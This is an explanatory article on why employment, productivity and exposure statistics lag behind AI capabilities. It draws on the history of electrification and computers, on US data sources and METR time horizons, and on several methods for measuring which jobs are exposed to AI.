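# Labor and productivity statistics as lagging signs of transformative AI

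## What transformative AI means in economic terms and what the statistics measure

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. A change of that size would alter how many people work, what they earn and how much an hour of work produces. Governments publish regular figures on all of these, so economists and AI forecasters watch them for signs that such a change is close or has begun. But statistical agencies designed the figures to track ordinary booms and recessions, and AI affects the figures only after people start using it.

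### Definitions of transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that funds work on risks from AI. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016, in the organization's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

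Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand how large a change it describes, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. Karnofsky's wording doesn't specify how quickly the change must happen, but a later definition does. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page that follows a dozen economic indicators, requires the transformation to happen in vastly less time than the Industrial Revolution took.

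In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, put the threshold for transformative AI at growth ten times faster than now, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. Annual growth would rise from 2.8 percent to about 32 percent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses nearly the same threshold, defining explosive growth as a year in which real gross world product (everything the world produces, adjusted for inflation) exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak prevents a recovery from a disaster from counting as explosive growth. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and output recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36 percent, but the world would still be poorer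 than before the disaster.

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold for transformative AI at growth of at least three to five times the historical average in total factor productivity, a measure of efficiency explained below. That threshold is well below Cotra's tenfold acceleration.

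Cotra's definition is also conditional. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes it as software that causes the tenfold acceleration if people use it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". It therefore describes a capability, namely what the software would do to growth if firms adopted it, whether or not they have, whereas the comparison with the Industrial Revolution describes an outcome, because a transition has to take place. Both kinds of definition are widely used. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI by capability, as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than humans and so, "if implemented", automate all human labor. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, use the term mainly for outcomes and use related terms, such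 as artificial general intelligence, for the technology itself. Karnofsky offered one definition of each kind. His second, more detailed one includes AI that can do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers. He noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

A capable system that nobody deploys can count as transformative under one definition and not the other. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model that can do any office job as well as a person for a tenth of the wage, and its government immediately classifies it. For five years nobody outside one building uses it. Kokotajlo describes a similar situation, a cold war in which the great powers hoard their AI and the world economy does not accelerate, although the technology to accelerate it exists. By Cotra's definition, transformative AI arrived on the day the laboratory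 finished the model, since firms across the economy would have profited from it. By the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, it has not arrived, because payrolls, wages and output are the same as if the laboratory had never built the model.

Kokotajlo also imagines a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. Hardly any employer would gain by using it, so it also fails Cotra's test, even if it is smarter than the classified model. Her definition requires ability at a price that employers would pay.

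Labor and productivity statistics can measure only economic outcomes. An employment series would be flat whether no capable AI system existed or one existed but was not being used.

### Employment, unemployment, hires and separations

Official labor statistics use narrow definitions, and the American ones are typical. People count as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week or were temporarily absent from a job. They count as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for it in the previous four weeks, or if they are on temporary layoff and expect to be recalled. Everyone else is outside the labor force, including students who are not looking for work and people who have given up looking. Hires are all additions to employers' payrolls during a month, and separations are all departures, whether workers quit, retire or lose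 their jobs.

Hires and separations are flows, which accumulate over a period. Employment is a stock, the number at one moment, and the flows change it:

employment at the end of the month = employment at the start + hires − separations

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults, 600 are employed, 30 are unemployed and 370 are outside the labor force. In a normal month, employers hire 24 people and 24 workers leave their jobs.

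| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) | 30 ÷ 630 = 4.8% |
| Employment-population ratio | employed ÷ adult population | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% |
| Hires rate | hires in the month ÷ employed | 24 ÷ 600 = 4% |
| Separations rate | separations in the month ÷ employed | 24 ÷ 600 = 4% |

Suppose employers then hire only 18 people in a month, while 24 leave as before. Hires have fallen by a quarter and employment by 1 percent, to 594. The unemployment rate depends on whether the six people who would otherwise have found work keep looking. If they do, it rises to 5.7 percent. If they enroll at a university and stop looking, it stays at 4.8 percent, because they no longer count as unemployed or as part of the labor force. The employment-population ratio falls to 59.4 percent either way.

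None of these measures captures hours. An employee whose week shrinks from forty hours to twenty is as employed as before.

### Output per hour and total factor productivity

Productivity is output per unit of input. As the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) points out, this means that longer working hours cannot by themselves count as productivity growth, even though they raise output. The most common version is labor productivity, or output per hour worked:

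labor productivity = Y ÷ L

Here Y is output adjusted for inflation and L is total hours. If the 600 workers put in 1 million hours a year and produce goods and services worth $60 million, labor productivity is $60 an hour.

That figure can rise to $75 in more than one way. Output may grow to $75 million while hours stay the same, or output may stay at $60 million while hours drop to 800,000. In the first country people have more to consume. In the second they have the same amount, with a fifth less work, which might mean long weekends for everyone or no job for every fifth worker. Productivity can even improve as the country gets poorer: if output falls by 10 percent and hours by 20 percent, output per hour goes up to $67.50. For small changes a simple rule holds:

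growth of labor productivity ≈ growth of output − growth of hours

A rise in output per hour means little unless we know whether output rose or hours fell. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects labor productivity to rise almost mechanically in an AI-driven transformation, since output would grow while labor input stayed flat or shrank.

Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. Economists use total factor productivity (TFP) to separate that effect from the rest. TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain, and the standard calculation weights each input by its share of national income:

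TFP growth = growth of output − a × growth of capital − (1 − a) × growth of hours

The weight a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1 − a is the labor share, the part paid to workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the American labor share at 60 percent, so a is 0.4. If output grows by 4 percent in a year, capital by 5 percent and hours by 1 percent, TFP growth is 4 − 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 percent. Labor productivity grows by 3 percent in the same year, with 1.4 points coming from TFP and 1.6 from the increase in capital per hour of work.

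*AI and the Economy* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can produce growth. AI can accumulate as another kind of capital, such as servers and software, or it can improve how an economy uses everything it has. Only the second raises TFP. If a country builds many data centers and earns an ordinary return on them, its output per hour will rise but its TFP will stay the same. Because TFP is the residual left after the subtraction, it also includes any error in measuring output, capital or hours.

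The formula converts the TFP threshold of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal into a growth rate that can be compared with Cotra's. If historical TFP growth is roughly 1 percent a year, their threshold is 3 to 5 percent. If capital also grows as fast as output and the labor share stays at 60 percent, output per hour grows at the TFP rate divided by 0.6, or 5 to 8.3 percent a year. With constant hours, the economy then doubles every nine to fourteen years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is only a sixth to a quarter of the growth rate Cotra has in mind. Two people who agree that transformative AI is ten years off may therefore expect quite different economies if they use different definitions.

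Output is an estimate, and AI may make it less accurate. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarizes work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalized services. If a family replaces a one-hour, $60 tutoring session with a free chatbot, measured output falls by $60 and hours worked fall by one until the family spends the money on something else. In the small country above, where output averages $60 an hour, labor productivity stays the same, however much the child learns.

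### Leading indicators, lagging indicators and signposts

Business cycle analysts sort statistics by their timing. A leading indicator moves before the economy turns. Building permits are one, because builders take them out months before they hire crews. A coincident indicator, such as the number of people on payrolls, moves with the economy. A lagging indicator moves only after the change it reflects has begun. The average length of unemployment is one, because it often keeps rising well into a recovery.

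These labels make sense only relative to some event. Employment and output per hour roughly coincide with an economic transformation, since changes in them are a large part of what the transformation would consist of. But they lag the date when a sufficiently capable AI system first exists, by however long firms need to adopt the system and reorganize around it.

Other series might show signs of transformative AI earlier. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's 2024 draft lists the computing power and energy that go into AI, along with stock prices and interest rates. Stock prices and interest rates can shift early because they depend on what investors expect, though investors can be wrong. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab focuses its tracker on direct measures of economic impact and leaves out the more speculative leading indicators, which makes the tracker more reliable but gives less advance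 warning.

Timing does not settle whether a statistic is informative. For that it has to be a signpost, an observation that should raise or lower one's estimate of how near transformative AI is. An observation raises the estimate only if it is more likely when transformative AI is near than when it is not, and "near" needs a date, say within five years. Probability theory gives the size of the adjustment:

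new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if transformative AI is near ÷ its probability if not)

Suppose someone puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a productivity jump of a given size would have a 40 percent chance of showing up by now if transformative AI were that near, and a 20 percent chance otherwise. Seeing the jump doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33 percent. Not seeing it multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.8, which lowers the probability to about 16 percent, so the absence of the jump is weaker evidence here than the jump would have been. If the jump were equally likely in both cases, neither result would be a reason to change the estimate.

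Many dramatic numbers are weak evidence of transformative AI because they have other plausible explanations. Output per hour may rise because AI is doing more of the work, or because a recession has closed the least productive firms. A combination of figures can be stronger evidence. Unusually fast output growth while total hours fall is hard to explain by a recession. If the lost hours are also concentrated in occupations with high exposure, meaning that AI could do or already does many of their tasks, fewer other explanations remain.

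Korinek and colleagues give a quiet labor market in 2026 as an example of a weak signpost. They model the American economy to 2030 under several assumptions about AI. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, and in their extreme one, growth reaches 15 percent a year. But the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Either would produce a fairly quiet labor market in 2026, so observing one should hardly change anyone's estimate of which scenario is more likely.

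## How long the statistics lag behind what AI can do

The lag runs from when an AI system can first do a piece of work to when published statistics show a resulting change in the economy that is too large to attribute to chance. It consists of several delays, some of which can overlap. The ranges below are rough estimates based on past technologies, early AI use and statistical agencies' release schedules.

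| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| From capability to a usable product | weeks | a year or two |
| From product to adoption | months | decades |
| From adoption to reorganized work | months | decades |
| From reorganized work to changed hiring or output | weeks | two years |
| From that change to survey, publication and revision | three weeks | two years |
| From publication to enough data to exclude chance | months | several years |

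The top four rows make up the economic lag, the time before AI affects the economy. The bottom two make up the statistical lag, the time before that effect shows up in the statistics.

Suppose a laboratory has a model in January 2027 that can process routine insurance claims. A vendor sells a product based on it from April, and insurers start buying it in October. By April 2028 they have rearranged their claims departments so that the software handles the simple cases, and in July they stop replacing claims handlers who leave. Hiring figures for July come out in September, and economists need four more months of figures before the drop stands out from ordinary variation. The total lag is 24 months, of which 18 are economic and 6 statistical. An economist who reports that AI has not reduced the hiring of claims handlers would be right in December 2027 but wrong in October 2028. Better surveys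 could shorten only the statistical lag.

When a technology spreads slowly, the two lags are harder to separate. If 5 percent of working hours become 20 percent more productive over five years, output per hour rises by 1 percent, or 0.2 percent a year. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, so the gain would not be visible in the statistics until years after it began. Measured productivity may even dip while firms reorganize, because statisticians don't count most of that effort as investment (the productivity J-curve).

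### Electric motors and computers

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to an article on History News Network. The economic historian Paul David used this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done little for productivity by then.

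According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, with nearly every branch taking part. They explain the delay by how factories adopted electric motors. Factories of the steam age ran their machines from long rotating shafts, and owners first used electric motors to turn sections of these shafts, with one motor for a group of machines. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Without the shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building with its machines in the order the work required, and one department could stop for changes without halting the rest. But this redesign usually required a new building, and it didn't pay to scrap an old one that still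 worked.

Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced generators in individual plants. Its share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification*, a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, likewise attributes the delay to money already sunk in older equipment, as well as to the slow development of long-distance transmission and of lenders willing to finance the change. But David and Wright attribute only part of the 1920s surge to electricity. Mass immigration had ended and real industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70 percent within a decade, so employers had strong reasons to get more out of each worker.

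*Powering Up Productivity*, by Fiszbein and colleagues, challenges the usual account. It compares industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, in counties nearer to and farther from early hydroelectric plants, between 1890 and 1940. Where electricity arrived, output per worker rose quickly and stayed higher, and changes in organization soon followed. The two accounts are compatible if most of the national delay came before adoption, while factories waited for cheap power or for their old equipment to wear out. In that case, a technology that doesn't have to wait for either could spread much faster. Britain's experience also suggests that countries that start late can catch up quickly. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones.

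In 1987, sixteen years after the first commercial microprocessor, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth in American output per hour sped up around 1995, and until 2004 it was about twice as fast as over the previous two decades. The speedup took so long partly because there was less computing in 1987 than Solow's remark suggests. David and Wright cite figures showing that computing equipment supplied at most 1.5 percent of the services that businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, and 13.8 percent in 1990. They judge that computers had spread through the economy by the late 1980s about as far as electrification had spread through American factories by the start of the century.

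The boom fits David's argument, but he and Wright, writing in the middle of it, warned against using the parallel to make predictions. They thought the history of electricity showed that a few flat years are no reason to dismiss a technology, but not that a surge must come, or when. The same applies to AI. If someone blames a lag for every flat series and never gives a date by which the effect should appear, no data could prove them wrong.

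### Why the lag may be shorter for AI

AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own, so it needs no new power lines or factory buildings. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a survey by Sidoti and McClain, who found in 2025 that 34 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. Factories took about four decades from the first generating stations to get half of their power from electricity. Upgrades are also faster with AI, because a firm that subscribes to an AI service may get a better model overnight, whereas a factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy and install one. A firm that has gone through the chain once can skip some of the steps the next time.

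The shortest lags are probably inside the AI companies. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every day of human work. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest rise, from late July, began when staff got a model that the public didn't yet have. If so, they didn't wait for a finished product. But these staff build AI and work mostly in code, and even they often have to step in. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

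Ordinary firms are much further behind. Around the start of 2026, fewer than one in five American firms used AI in any capacity, and fewer still used it directly to produce goods or services, according to Census Bureau figures cited in a review by Brookings, a Washington think tank. The Stanford lab describes adoption as widespread, based on a survey of firms in four countries by Yotzov and colleagues. The lab also finds that workers' self-reported use of AI has generally risen, though some recent workplace surveys show a reversal.

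None of these figures measures how far firms have reorganized. A firm can truthfully say it uses AI whether it has one clerk drafting letters with a chatbot or has rebuilt its claims department around software. The clerk's chatbot is closer to an electric motor turning a factory's old shafts. The case for a shorter lag is therefore strong for the first two steps, where use has spread in a few years. It is weaker for reorganization, which was the slow part for computers. Brookings expects lasting effects to take years to appear in data on employment, output or productivity.

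### Release schedules and gaps in official data

The main American data sources differ in speed and detail. Beech (2026) reviews most of them in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* and concludes that they cannot yet show whether or how AI is changing the labor market.

| Source | Frequency and usual delay | What it measures | What it cannot show about AI |
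|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey (Current Population Survey) | Monthly, about three weeks after the survey week | Employment and unemployment by age and broad occupation | Reliable trends for a single occupation, such as programmers |
| Payroll survey (Current Employment Statistics) | Monthly, usually the same day as the household survey | Jobs and hourly earnings by industry | Which occupations or age groups gain or lose |
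| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Monthly, about five weeks after the month ends | Openings, hires and separations by industry | Which occupations employers stop hiring for |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Quarterly, five to six months after the quarter ends | Nearly all jobs, by industry and place | Occupations, ages, or what people do at work |
| Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics | Quarterly, with a delay of four to six months | Workers' moves between employers, and their earnings | Occupations |
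| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Annual, with a delay of about six months | Jobs and pay in detailed occupations | Changes within the year, or independent contractors |
| Annual industry accounts | Annual, often a year or more after the year ends | Output, hours, capital and productivity by industry | Which firms use AI, or whether AI caused a gain |

The faster sources leave out most of what a researcher would want to know about AI. In the insurance example, the first hiring figures come from the job openings survey, which covers only about 16,000 workplaces and combines insurers with banks and other financial firms. A sharp fall in hiring of claims handlers would cause only a small dip in that total. The annual occupational survey counts claims handlers, but its figures arrive later and cannot distinguish a hiring freeze from a wave of resignations. Four months of extra data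 is therefore an optimistic allowance for the last step. To detect an effect half as large, economists need about four times as many observations, and the agencies later revise many of the figures.

Beech points out that surveys of AI use often ask firms only for a yes or no, and that researchers cannot connect the answers to what later happens to those firms' workers. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, gives the example of a report that the tech sector lost 57,000 jobs in a year. That number alone doesn't show that coding agents displaced 57,000 developers.

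Private payroll records fill part of the gap. The Stanford lab publishes monthly employment trends from ADP, which handles payroll for one in six American workers. Its June 2026 update ran through April and covered more than 730 occupations. No official source in the table offers that combination of speed and detail. However, to keep the comparison consistent, the lab follows only the 25,000 firms that stayed in the data for five years. The sample would therefore miss a company founded in 2024 that uses AI agents to do with ten people what used to take a hundred, as well as any older competitor it put out of business.

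### What a 24-month lag hides

While the statistics catch up, AI keeps improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures that improvement by a model's time horizon. If a model has a time horizon of one hour, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert an hour. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, runs each model on every task six times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

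Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of November 20, find that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth during a lag is then:

growth in time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a lag of 24 months corresponds to a factor of 2^(24 ÷ 3.6), or about 100. In the insurance example, the economic lag accounts for a factor of 32 and the statistical lag for a factor of 3.2. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at about 131 days for models since 2023 and about 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

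| Doubling time | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times | 102 times |
| 131 days | 2.6 times | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| 196 days | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 13 times |

If the pace holds, the factor of 100 fits the next two years better than the last two. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Using newer and harder tasks, Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is a 27-fold rise in 20 months, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have made it 47-fold.

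The calculation implies that today's employment figures are mostly evidence about AI systems much weaker than today's. If the lag is two years, a study that finds no effect in late 2026 is evidence about the systems of late 2024, and provides little evidence of what current models will do once firms have integrated them into their work.

The growth in METR's time horizons does not imply that AI has become 100 times more valuable. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR warns that they are "cleaner" than most paid work and that horizons vary widely between fields. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Multiplying a horizon by the same factor also does not always represent the same increase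 in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The gap between AI's performance on tests and in daily work may be as large as the gap caused by the lag in statistics. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's time horizons with figures OpenAI released on its own research work, both at 80 percent success. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. The ratio is uncertain because Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting a different capability index into METR's units, but even a ratio a tenth as large would mean that the tests greatly overstate performance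 on this work.

The value of a longer horizon also depends on the work. In an office where 70 percent of the hours go to tasks that take less than an hour, a model with a one-hour horizon can already attempt most of the work. A horizon a hundred times longer would add at most the other 30 percent, increasing the hours AI could take on by at most 43 percent. But a client who pays only for finished month-long projects might get almost nothing from the one-hour model and a great deal from the one with the longer horizon.

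## How researchers decide which jobs are exposed to AI

Many things besides AI affect employment, so most studies compare exposed jobs, in which AI could do much of the work, with unexposed jobs, in which it could do little. If a recession hits both groups equally, the difference between them may still show an effect of AI. But the comparison depends on sorting the jobs correctly. Suppose AI has cut employment by 10 percent in the jobs it affects. If a fifth of the jobs labeled exposed are unaffected and a fifth of those labeled unexposed are affected, employment falls by 8 percent in the exposed group and 2 percent in the unexposed group. The study then finds an effect of 6 percentage points instead of 10.

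Some exposure scores measure how much of an occupation's work AI could do, and others measure how much it already does. The two kinds can rank the same job quite differently.

### Rating tasks by what AI could speed up

Many later studies use the ratings that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) published in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that covers 1,016 occupations and lists 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality. A task gets one of three values:

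- 1 if the LLM could do this by itself
- 0.5 if it would need additional software, such as a connection to a company's records
- 0 if it could not do this either way

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with those that O\*NET classifies as core counting twice as much as supplemental ones. Here is the calculation for an invented job, a property claims handler with four tasks:

| Task | Type | Value | Weight |
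|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters explaining decisions | Core | 1 | 2/7 |
| Check claims against policy records | Core | 0.5 | 2/7 |
| Inspect damaged buildings | Core | 0 | 2/7 |
| Summarize short case notes | Supplemental | 1 | 1/7 |

The claims handler's score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 7, or 57 percent. The half value for record checking is a compromise. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound that counts such tasks as 0, which would give 43 percent, and an upper bound that counts them as 1, which would give 71 percent.

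These numbers don't measure how much of a job will disappear. A task can get a 1 even if a person still has to do half the work, and Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. They estimated that 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with more than half exposed.

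The ratings are also subjective. The human raters knew AI well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and they mostly rated general activities without knowing which job each belonged to. Casino cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", for instance, but the cashier has to do so in person. GPT-4, which rated the tasks separately, chose the same value as the humans only about 66 percent of the time. The two agreed more closely on whole occupations, where some of the errors average out.

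Even so, some of the best-known findings about AI and jobs are based on these ratings. For example, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them in reporting a 19 percent employment gap for young workers.

### Observed exposure

People may not use AI for a task even if it could speed up the work. Eloundou and colleagues gave the top rating to authorizing drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory, economists writing for Anthropic, found no sign in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) that people used the company's AI model, Claude, for this task. They therefore proposed a measure called observed exposure, which combines the 2023 ratings with records of how people used Claude in August and November 2025.

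A task counts only if it is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and Claude's records show enough work-related use. It then gets full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if Claude only assists. Anthropic defines automation as AI performing a task directly and augmentation as AI collaborating with a person, and in its first analysis of Claude conversations the split was 43 to 57 percent. For tasks with both kinds of use, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the formula:

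task value = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share of use

Finally, the task values are averaged using the share of working time that each task takes. The claims handler's score might look like this:

| Task | Share of time | Use of Claude at work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters explaining decisions | 30% | Common, one-fifth automated | 0.6 |
| Check claims against policy records | 40% | Too rare to count | 0 |
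| Inspect damaged buildings | 20% | Not feasible | 0 |
| Summarize short case notes | 10% | Common, fully automated | 1 |

Observed exposure is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1, or 28 percent, about half the earlier score. If insurers then connected Claude to their records and fully automated the checking, observed exposure would rise to 68 percent, while the score based on the 2023 ratings would stay at 57 percent. Observed exposure can exceed the older score because it stops discounting a task for needing extra software once people use that software.

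In computer and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory put the feasible share of tasks at 94 percent and the share covered by observed use at 33 percent. They conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. That is probably right, but some of the gap arises because their coverage measure gives assistance half the weight of full automation. If people used Claude for every feasible task and it only ever assisted them, coverage would still be 47 percent. The 33 percent could mean that Claude fully automates a third of the work, or that it assists with two-thirds.

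Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers have 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have zero coverage. Using this measure, Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some evidence of slower hiring of young workers in exposed occupations.

### Substitution, complementarity and the O-ring model

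AI substitutes for workers if it reduces the demand for their labor, and complements them if it makes their labor more valuable. This differs from the distinction between automated and assisting use. An AI assistant that doubles claims handlers' speed may let an insurer employ half as many. But software that writes all their letters may leave handlers more time for inspections and make each handler more valuable to the insurer.

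AI's effect on an occupation depends partly on which tasks it takes over. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that when automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so wages rise but fewer people qualify. When it removes the hardest tasks, more people can do the job and wages tend to fall. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* cites official projections that the number of bookkeeping clerks will fall by 6 percent over a decade, while the number of accountants will grow by 5 percent. Both work with ledgers, but accountants also apply tax law to particular clients and take legal responsibility for audits.

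Gans and Goldfarb go further and argue that a single task AI cannot do may protect a whole job. Their model in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) builds on one that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring model, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n

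If any task has a quality of zero, the whole output is worthless. An insurer that automates everything except inspections still needs someone to inspect the buildings.

Automation also gives workers more time for whatever remains. Suppose the claims handler spends two hours a day on each of the four tasks, that this produces a quality of 1 in each, and that quality rises in proportion to time. Output is then 1. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the general case, which in these units is:

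output after automating k of n tasks = θ^k × (n ÷ (n − k))^(n − k)

Here θ is the quality of the automated work. If AI writes the letters, the handler can spend a third more time on each of the other three tasks, and output becomes θ × (4/3)³, or 2.37 × θ. Output rises even if the letters are only half as good as before. If AI does three tasks as well as the handler did, the handler spends all eight hours on inspections and output quadruples, even though an index that adds up tasks would call the job 75 percent automated. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that the usual exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another.

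The O-ring argument's weak point is its assumption that quality keeps rising with the time spent on a task. An eight-hour roof inspection is not four times as good as a two-hour one. An insurer would more likely have each handler inspect four times as many buildings, and would need only a quarter of its handlers unless the number of claims grew. That number depends on storms and burst pipes, not on the cost of processing a claim. In a business where lower prices bring in many more customers, the same productivity gain could increase employment. The O-ring argument is therefore better at explaining why an occupation survives than at predicting how many people it will employ.

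Employers can also change what a job consists of. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a radiologist whose hospital adopts AI to read images. The hospital could have one person handle both the remaining consultations and oversight of the AI, or split these tasks between two specialists. A study that treats the occupation as a fixed list of tasks would miss much of what happens to the radiologist.

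Average scores also don't show how exposure varies across a job's tasks. If one job has four tasks rated 0.5 and another has two rated 1 and two rated 0, both score 50 percent when the tasks count equally. But only the second has tasks that AI cannot speed up, and these may keep a person in the job. Imas thinks workers are most at risk in jobs with few tasks. A truck driver may have a low exposure score because an LLM cannot drive, but a company has a strong reason to try to automate driving because it would save the entire wage.

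A comment under Imas's essay points out that O-ring jobs could disappear abruptly. Automating the last task may be worthwhile only after tools exist for all the others, and until then workers become more valuable. If so, employment and wages in a highly exposed occupation could look healthy until shortly before they collapsed.

### Outdated ratings and one company's data

The 2023 ratings assume an LLM that can read at most 2,000 words at a time and has no information about recent events. Current AI agents can search the web and operate office software. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) rated the tasks again for 2026 systems. Fewer tasks needed extra software, because AI could now do some of them directly. More tasks got a zero, because the new method required the AI models doing the rating to use evidence about each task, such as whether it involves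 physical work. This made them less likely to assume that AI would save time. A change in scores between 2023 and 2026 can therefore reflect a change in method as well as progress in AI.

Newer ratings can be worse for studying earlier years. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) notes that a rating based on 2026 models does not measure which jobs were exposed in 2022, before generative AI spread. A researcher who used it to study hiring in 2023 would count some jobs as exposed even though AI could not yet do much of the work in them. Using 2023 ratings to study hiring in late 2026 might leave some heavily exposed jobs in the comparison group. Either mistake can make a real effect look smaller, as in the example at the start of this section.

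Different scores also agree less than they seem to. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses three AI models to rate tasks by a different standard, based on reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.9 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the correlation drops to about 0.4 among the tasks left after screening out physical work. Much of the agreement thus comes from the easy step of separating desk work from physical work. A study comparing programmers with cooks should get similar results from either measure, but one comparing programmers with lawyers might not.

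Observed exposure is more up to date, but it covers only one company's product. People use Claude heavily for programming, which pushes programmers up the ranking. If a call center automates its work with a competitor's model, that use will not appear in Claude's records, so a score of zero does not mean that nobody in an occupation uses AI. Massenkoff and McCrory report that the ranking of jobs hardly changes when they build their measure in many other ways, such as with different weights for automation. However, reweighting Claude's data cannot show what people do with other products.

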